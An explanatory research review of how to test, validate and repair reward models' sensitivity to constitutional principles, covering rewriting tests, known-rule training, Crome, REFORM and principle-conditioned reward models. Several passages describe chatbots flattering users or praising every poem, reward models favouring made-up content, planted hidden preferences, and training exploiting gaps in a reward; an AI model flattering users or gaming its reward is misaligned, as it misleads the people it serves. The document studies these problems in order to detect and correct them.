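Much of this evidence concerns a single model, v2. It appears in Jiang's and Revel's studies and was one of the five reward models in Fein and colleagues' tests of length and other biases. The other four were all close to the state of the art. Detailed results for v2 may not apply to newer reward models, which are usually much larger and built on different language models.

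### Scoring text without rewriting it

The 2025 vocabulary experiment by Christian and colleagues, which needed no rewriting, found "striking differences" between Marx's two models. The models differed in their lowest-scoring tokens as well as in the contrast between "love" and "freedom" at the top. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, which suggests an emphasis on harmlessness. The Llama-based model's lowest-scoring tokens were mostly fragments of code, which the researchers connect with helpfulness.

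Some of the gaps are narrow. The Llama-based model gave "freedom" 3.36 and "LOVE" 3.25, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means that a judge would pick "freedom" only about 53% of the time. Lower-case "love" scored 2.28, so a judge would pick "freedom" over it about 75% of the time. Capital letters made more difference than the choice between "freedom" and "LOVE". The broader pattern is better evidence than any one pair of words. The 2026 study by Christian and colleagues confirmed that pattern and found differences beyond relationships and achievement. In answer to positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models did so for words about care, loyalty and sanctity.

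These results cast doubt on Marx's explanation that the two models look alike because they share training data. Even though that data included more than 630,000 comparisons, the models still ranked words about relationships and achievement very differently. Christian and colleagues suggest that the developer's training method, which preserves the base model's ability to generate text, may have helped maintain these differences.

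There are several ways to reconcile the two sets of results:

- The models may differ on single words but treat full responses alike.
- Marx's principles may not touch the values on which the models differ.
- The shared rewrite effect may be hiding real differences.

A tester could investigate the second possibility with the statements that divided the voters. If the Llama-based model still shows no stronger preference for individual liberty, and a control rewrite rules out polish as the reason, then the differences between words probably matter little for full responses. But there is some evidence that they carry over to longer text, since an automated search in the 2025 study for high-scoring sequences of up to nine tokens produced similar patterns.

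Scoring the whole vocabulary can also uncover problems that nobody thought to test for. In the Llama-based model, "homosexuals" scored −11.31 as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever, below "jihadists" at −11.06. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately often in the rejected responses of the training data. If a rewriter makes a response less prejudiced by deleting the name of a group, the score may rise because the name is gone, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the reward model rewards fairness.

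The vocabulary method also has off-target effects. Common English words tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers accounted for how positive each word was, this still held in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question and in eight for the "worst thing" question.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes another way to find unexpected problems, in which a language model proposes a possible bias, tests whether the reward model favours it, and refines the most promising ideas over several rounds. This worked better than generating many ideas at once and keeping the best. The researchers found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours responses with redundant spaces or made-up content. A reward model could score well on "The AI should tell the truth" in Marx's test because truthful rewrites are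 also more polished, and still favour convincing made-up content.

### Training a reward model on a known rule

None of these results shows that a rewriting test measures sensitivity correctly, because nobody knows the true sensitivities of the models involved. A stronger check is to train a reward model whose values the tester already knows:

1. Choose a rule that is easy to verify, such as "the response that asks the user a clarifying question wins".
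2. Take an existing preference dataset, keep the pairs in which only one response follows the rule, and label that response as chosen.
3. Train one reward model on these labels and another on the same pairs with their original human labels.
4. Run the rewriting test on both models, with the rule as one of about twenty principles.

If the test works, the principle about clarifying questions should rank first for the first model and clearly lower for the second. The other principles should have small effects in the first model, except where their rewrites also add questions. If "The AI should have good qualities" still ranks first, the test mostly measures something else.

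The tester also has to confirm that the model learned the rule and not a shortcut. If responses with clarifying questions are usually shorter, the model may have learned to reward short responses. The tester can check this by scoring some new pairs in which the longer response is the one that asks a question. Without this check, the tester couldn't tell whether a poor result came from the rewriting test or from the training.

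To make the check more informative, the tester could apply the rule to only a quarter or half of the pairs and see whether the measured sensitivity rises with the strength of the rule. The tester could also repeat the training with a different base model to see whether the test still recovers the rule when the inherited values differ. For honesty, the tester could use factual questions with known answers and label the correct response as chosen.

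A small team can afford to train reward models for these tests. For their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues trained reward models with two and three billion parameters on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, using a method that updates only a small set of added weights. They published the models, which differ in known ways in how they rank words, so a tester could run a rewriting test on them without training any.

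Several studies have done parts of this check. Marx, Jiang and Revel all tested reward models that other people had trained, so at most they could compare models trained with and without harmlessness data, which contains thousands of people's judgements rather than one rule. Reber and colleagues tested RATE on problems with known answers, but only by altering the texts or replacing the reward model with a sentiment classifier.

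Christian and colleagues planted a known preference in a language model. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to favour ten words about authority, then compared several measures of how the model had changed. The obvious measure is log q − log p, where p is a word's probability before fine-tuning and q is its probability afterwards. But this exaggerates changes in words that the model would almost never use. A rise from one in a trillion to one in a billion gives 6.9, while a rise from 10% to 30% gives only 1.1. The measure that recovered the ten words best weights the difference by the average probability:

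½(p + q)(log q − log p).

The first word then gets a value close to zero, and the second gets 0.22. This experiment validated a measure for single words in a language model, but the same design would work for rewriting tests of reward models.

Wang and colleagues come closer, because they introduced synthetic biases and checked how many their method could find. Finding them is enough for a bias search, but a sensitivity test must also estimate how strong each bias is compared with the reward model's other preferences.

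## Using the results to choose, audit or retrain a reward model

In *Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models*, Marx proposes three uses for the method: finding a reward model that suits someone's values, checking with few resources whether a reward model follows a set of principles, and diagnosing misaligned behaviour. All three require some idea of how large an effect should be, and all three assume that a language model trained on the scores will behave in line with them.

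### Choosing, checking and diagnosing

A charity choosing among several reward models to train a chatbot for its members could have them vote on principles, then pick the model most sensitive to the winners. But popular principles such as honesty are unlikely to distinguish the models, so the charity should test questions on which its members differ from other people. If they put the common good ahead of individual liberty, for example, it can have a rewriter produce two versions of each response, one favoring each value, so that both have the rewriter's polish, and see which version each model scores higher.

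If no candidate fits, the charity may have to train its own reward model. When Christian and colleagues trained reward models on different preference datasets, the gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based models depended on the amount of data but little on the choice of dataset. A group that can collect only a few thousand comparisons should therefore expect the base model's leanings to remain after training and try more than one base model.

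An auditor starts instead from a published constitution and looks for principles whose rewrites leave the reward model's scores unchanged or lower them. A clearly negative effect is the most useful finding, because polish usually raises scores and so is unlikely to explain a drop. An effect near zero is harder to interpret, since the rewrites may have failed or the principle may not apply to the source texts. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tests whether a reward model stays reliable when users make typing errors or responses change style, and its statistical approach also suits this audit. It compares the reward model's confidence on paired original and altered samples, and reports the size and statistical significance of the shift. An auditor needs both, because with enough texts even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant.

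Rewriting replies can help a developer diagnose a chatbot that already misbehaves. Suppose it praises every poem that users show it. The developer can collect these replies, have a rewriter replace the praise with a fair assessment, and score both versions with the reward model. If the rewritten replies score lower, the reward model favours the praise, and training on it would have encouraged the habit. The chatbot may have flattered users before reinforcement learning began, so the developer can also check copies saved before and during that stage. The strongest test is to repair the reward model, repeat the training and see whether the flattery declines.

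### Whether more sensitivity is better

A reward model can be too sensitive to a principle. Bai and colleagues ran into something like this in the second stage of Constitutional AI. A language model used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model learned from those choices and from human judgements of helpfulness. The chatbot was then trained on the reward model's scores. Chatbots trained for too long added the same comforting phrases to most of their replies to hostile queries. When a user who had shown no sign of distress asked a general question about whether terrorist attacks can be justified, one chatbot condemned them, offered to listen if the user was struggling, and ended with "You are valid, valued, and cared for."

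The reward model behind these replies would probably have done well in Marx's test. A rewriter told to make a curt response more caring might add a phrase like that, and the score would rise even though the phrase only mentions care and nothing in the question called for it.

A tester can separate a value from talk about the value by writing edits that contain one without the other. Suppose the query is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the principle is honesty.

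| Original answer | Edited answer | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Canberra | Rise |
| Sydney | To be completely honest, Sydney | Stay the same or fall |
| Canberra | I always tell the truth: Canberra | Stay about the same |

If the second and third edits raise the score as much as the first, the reward model is responding to the vocabulary of honesty.

Overreaction needs a different check, because many virtues can be overdone. The tester can rewrite each text to be slightly kinder, clearly kinder and extravagantly kind. A good reward model would score one of the first two highest. Marx's test uses one rewrite per principle, so it can't show whether the score keeps rising once a text has more of a virtue than people want.

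One of Bai and colleagues' remedies directly limited the reward model's sensitivity. When the model that compared answers reasoned step by step, it gave probabilities close to 0% or 100% that one answer was better. The researchers moved these probabilities into the range from 40% to 60% before training the reward model on them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, while a 99% preference corresponds to 4.6 points. The reward model therefore learned to react less strongly to each difference in harmlessness. Without this step, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses, and the researchers judged informally that it behaved better with it.

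### Setting a target

The Bradley-Terry formula also gives a way to decide how large an effect should be. If a share p of human judges prefers the rewrite to the source text, the matching score gap is

target effect = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If 75% of judges prefer an honest rewrite, the target effect is 1.1 points. An effect of 2.5 is too large because it corresponds to 92% of judges preferring the rewrite, and an effect of 0.3 is too small because it corresponds to 57%. If a reward model uses another scale, the tester first has to find the conversion factor that best fits human choices on ordinary pairs of responses.

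The judges have to see the same pairs that the reward model scored. A survey about how much people value honesty can't measure how much they value a particular correction. The rewrite may also have changed the length or tone, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people often react to such changes differently from reward models. If the judges and the reward model see the same two texts, any off-target change affects both the judgments and the scores.

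This needs only a modest survey. Twenty principles would take 2,000 judgements, with 100 pairs per principle and one judgement per pair. At that size, a result of 75% for one principle has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish it from 92% but not from 80%. If the aim is to suit a particular group, the judges should come from that group.

Human preferences are sometimes the wrong target. Judges may prefer a confident falsehood because they don't know the answer, or flattery because it is pleasant. For honesty, the tester can give judges the correct answer before they choose. For flattery, the developer may decide that the reward model should be stricter than the judges, but that is a value judgment that can't come from the measurements.

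### Whether sensitivity predicts behaviour

Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute translates into the behaviour of a language model trained on it. Theory gives a partial answer. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the reward score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with the size of the penalty set by a number β. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), which concerns reward models that score individual steps of reasoning, uses the known solution to this problem. For two responses A and B to the same query, it implies

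trained odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

If A is a rewrite and B is its source text, the difference in the exponent is the effect that a rewriting test measures. Suppose an honest version scores 1.2 points above a dishonest one and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of the honest version by e^2.4, or about 11. If the starting model chose the honest version over the dishonest one 20% of the time, the trained model would choose it 73% of the time. If it started at 1%, it would reach only 10%.

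The trained model's behaviour therefore depends on both the starting model and the effect. Errors in the effect also matter a great deal, since doubling it to 2.4 points would multiply the odds by about 120 instead of 11. The paper uses the same exponential to explain how a flawed step with a falsely high score can become disproportionately likely. Real training rarely reaches this ideal solution, and a chatbot has many more than two possible responses. If tidy lists raise the reward more than honesty does and are easier to produce, training may mostly produce tidy lists.

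Experiments give mixed evidence on how much of a reward model's preference survives training. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) planted a preference for odd patterns, such as a short string of emojis, that applied only when a document contained a rare marker. The planted examples made up 1% of the training data. For each of two datasets, they trained 50 language models with access to the documents and 50 without, then measured how much the marker raised the probability of the pattern. At a threshold that falsely flagged at most 10% of the models trained without the documents, they detected 67% of the models trained with them on one dataset and 60% on the other. They conclude that reinforcement learning weakens a reward model's biases.

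That conclusion may not extend to common behaviour. A language model almost never writes the planted pattern at first, and by the formula above, the pattern can stay rare even after a large relative increase. Politeness and confident phrasing are already frequent, so an equally strong preference for them could have a much more visible effect.

A reward model's broader preferences do seem to carry over to the language models trained on it. When Liu and colleagues trained language models on their repaired reward model, the responses were less sycophantic as well as shorter. The repair also helped when the reward model was used only to pick the best of several finished responses.

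*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, using a reward whose sensitivities the researchers set themselves. They calculated the reward as a weighted sum of scores for separate behaviours. They then changed one or two weights, selected the highest-scoring response to each query from a fixed pool, and fine-tuned a language model on the selected responses. They did this with three models of 12 to 20 billion parameters.

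Giving conservative arguments more weight and liberal arguments less made all three models more conservative, even on political topics absent from training. Increasing the weight on helpfulness made them more helpful but also more harmful. The two controls worked largely independently, although a higher helpfulness weight made some models more liberal, particularly Gemma when its weights strongly favoured conservative arguments.

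Gaebler and colleagues also tested how bias in human-style preference labels passes through an ordinary reward model to a chatbot. They altered the labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes, trained neural reward models on them, and used those models to select responses for training the chatbot. The more bias they added, the more often the chatbot recommended stereotypical jobs. It also recommended stereotypical films more often, although film recommendations were not part of the training.

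These results make it plausible that a correctly measured sensitivity predicts which way behaviour will change. But selecting from a fixed pool optimizes the score less strongly than reinforcement learning does. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot keeps writing new responses and can find ways to raise the score that no response in the pool contained.

None of these experiments measured reward models' sensitivity to constitutional principles by rewriting text and then checked the measurements against language models trained with those reward models. Marx's proposal to have people talk to language models trained with different reward models could provide this check. A researcher could measure the honesty sensitivity of ten reward models, train a copy of the same chatbot with each, and have people rate the chatbots' honesty without knowing which reward model was used. If honesty sensitivity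 is a useful measure, more sensitive reward models should produce more honest chatbots. But with ten models, the correlation between sensitivity and rated honesty would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

Gaebler and colleagues released 445 sets of fine-tuned weights, together with the fitted rewards and the training responses. A tester could run rewriting tests on those rewards and check whether the results match the behaviour of the corresponding models, without repeating much of the training.

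### Retraining on rewritten pairs

A tester who finds a fault can turn the rewrites into training data. Srivastava and colleagues do this with Crome, their method for training reward models on causal rubrics, which adds two kinds of answer pairs. For the first kind, a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, chooses the attributes, then edits one at a time to improve weaker answers and worsen better ones. The second kind pairs answers, both rewritten and original, with an unrelated query and labels them as ties. The researchers keep only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these along with the original data.

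For a tied pair with score difference Δ, the training loss is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], which is lowest when the two scores are equal.

If the rewriter makes every improved answer both more accurate and better formatted, a reward model could learn to reward the formatting. Ties also help prevent this. When the two answers are paired with an unrelated query, neither is relevant but the formatting difference remains, so the tie label teaches the reward model to ignore it. Every version of Crome with some kind of tie outperformed the version without ties.

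The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that creates extra training pairs from responses already in the dataset.

| Training method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

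Crome's largest improvement was in safety, but it was less accurate than RRM on hard chat questions. Some of Crome's lead over standard training may come from having more data, which also accounted for much of RewardExplainer's gain. The comparison with RRM is fairer because RRM also adds data.

Crome also chose better responses than the standard reward model. Gemma-2-9B wrote up to 32 answers to each RewardBench query, each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and GPT-4 compared the selections. With 32 answers, GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better 44.8% of the time and the standard model's better 21.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. On a safety test, Crome's choices complied with harmful requests less often than the standard model's and refused harmless ones about as often.

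Crome's method of pairing answers with an unrelated query and labelling them as tied suits accuracy and relevance better than it suits some constitutional principles. An answer about Canberra is useless to someone who asked for a soup recipe, whether or not it gets the capital right. But an answer containing a racial slur is worse than the same answer without it, whatever the query. Labelling those two as tied would teach the reward model to ignore the slur when the answer is off topic. Someone adapting Crome to a constitution would need to avoid tying answers that differ on such principles.

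Crome needs a list of good attributes, but REFORM, described in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), searches for failures without one. To find a good response with a low score, a language model trained on the human preferences proposes several likely next words at each point. The search picks the word that the reward model scores lowest, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. To find a bad response with a high score, REFORM uses a second language model trained on reversed preferences, and the search picks the word with the highest score. This second model has learned to write harmful text, so it produces bad responses more readily than an aligned rewriter would.

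A variant counts as a failure if it is good but scores below the original bad response, or is bad but scores above the original good one. Pathmanathan and Huang look for failures only among the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, because earlier work suggests these pairs influence the model most. They then add the failures to the training data with the correct labels.

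On the hh-rlhf data, REFORM raised the number of training pairs from 42,537 to 46,790, while RRM used 340,296. The REFORM reward models generally lost less accuracy than the others when a language model made the test responses wordier, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, but not when capital letters were changed. Accuracy on the unaltered test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on hh-rlhf and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second safety dataset. Each test set has 512 pairs, so accuracy fell by three pairs and nine pairs. Language models trained with the repaired reward model on the second dataset also gave somewhat less harmful responses.

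REFORM finds examples of failure without explaining them, as Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge. A rewriting test could explain them by measuring which principles separate the failures from ordinary responses. The search also depends on each of the two language models writing the kind of response it is meant to write. If the "good" model writes a harmful response, a low score is correct, and adding that response to the training data as a failure would damage the reward model. The researchers checked a sample with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 but suggest that people could label the examples more reliably.

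After either kind of retraining, the tester should repeat the rewriting test with a different rewriter, because a reward model trained on Gemini's rewrites may have learned to recognise Gemini's way of making an answer worse. The tester should also include attributes that the retraining didn't target, since the attempt to remove length bias from the NCSOFT model may have made it penalise complexity.

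### Rewards with visible weights

Marx suggests training reward models with a separate internal feature for each principle, so that users could choose the principles they value most. *From Constitutions to Control* describes a working system with a similar aim, though it keeps the principles outside the network. Gaebler and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 rubric items. Each item defines one behaviour and includes a scoring scale and a quotation from the constitution. Harsh feedback and overly soft feedback are separate items, so a higher score always means more of the behaviour, and the reward can penalise both extremes.

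Many items rarely apply, so the experiments used 89 of them. The language model about to be trained scored a pool of responses on each item and ranked the responses under the constitution. The researchers then found the item weights that best predicted the rankings. Anyone can read these weights, which makes an audit much easier than with an ordinary reward model.

A fault was immediately visible in the weights. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but Gemma's weight on it was positive, meaning that Gemma's own rankings under the constitution favoured it. Qwen's weight was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. The researchers replaced the weight with a penalty. They then asked the trained models to rate poems, mathematical solutions and arguments, each presented once by a user who liked it and once by a user who didn't. Larger penalties substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings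 in all three models, but some gap remained, partly because the scoring was imprecise.

Scoring sycophancy required changing the user's query, because praise for a poem may be sincere and the response alone doesn't show whether it is. The grader removes the user's opinion from the query, gets a new response from the same chatbot, and checks whether the assessment has changed. The test for discrimination is the same, except that the grader removes demographic details. The arbitrary constants in Bradley-Terry scores don't affect the result, even though the query changes, because the grader compares the chatbot's two assessments and not their reward scores.

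Item scores can be wrong even when their weights are visible. In these experiments, the same model scored the items, ranked the responses and was then trained, so a blind spot could affect all three steps. A rewriting test would help check the scores. Rewriting a response to change one item should change that item's score and leave unrelated scores alone, and a change in polish should leave the total reward about the same. Gaebler and colleagues also adjusted only a few of the 329 behaviours, and they warn that training may exploit any behaviour the rubric leaves out. The reward has not yet been tested in full reinforcement learning.

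### Stating the principle to the reward model

*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model, built on Qwen3-8B, that takes a principle, a query and several responses as input. It generates its reasoning, then scores and ranks the responses according to the principle. A developer who wants shorter answers or gentler refusals can edit the principle instead of collecting new preference data.

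The researchers wrote 200 principles, used 150 for training and kept 50 for a benchmark. Ten language models wrote the benchmark's responses, four others ranked them, and two people checked each ranking. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-8B without the special training | 71.3% |
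| RewardAnything trained and used without principles | 67.4% |
| The Llama-based model that Marx tested | 64.8% |

A reward model that was never given a principle still ranked 67.4% of the pairs correctly, presumably because responses that follow a principle tend to be better in other ways too. The benefit of giving the model the principle is therefore closer to the 14.5-point gain over that baseline than to the full 81.9%.

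On a benchmark that pairs correct, plain answers with wrong but detailed and well-formatted ones, RewardAnything was right 84.4% of the time when given a principle that put accuracy above presentation. Marx's Llama-based model scored 49.4%. Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% without RewardAnything's special training, so that training accounts for only part of the difference.

Yu and colleagues also trained a chatbot using one written principle and 2,000 queries, with no preference data. The principle was to refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives and avoid refusing safe requests. The trained chatbot refused slightly fewer safe requests and gave more constructive refusals to unsafe ones than either the original chatbot or one trained with a leading conventional reward model. This is direct evidence that a stated principle can shape trained behaviour, though it comes from a single principle.

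The 200 principles cover content, structure, tone, logic and style. Whether the reward model follows contested moral principles equally well is an open question. A rewriting test could answer it by scoring the same two texts under two different principles. If y is the source text, y′ is its rewrite under principle P₁, and s is the score, the quantity to measure is

[s(P₁, y′) − s(P₁, y)] − [s(P₂, y′) − s(P₂, y)].

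Suppose an honesty rewrite raises the score from 2 to 4 when the stated principle is honesty, and from 2 to 3.5 when it is brevity. The difference between the two rises is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so most of the original rise had nothing to do with the stated principle. Both rises compare the same texts, so the effect of the rewriter's polish cancels as long as polish adds the same amount to the score under both principles. The tester can make this correction without a second rewrite, which isn't possible with a conventional reward model.
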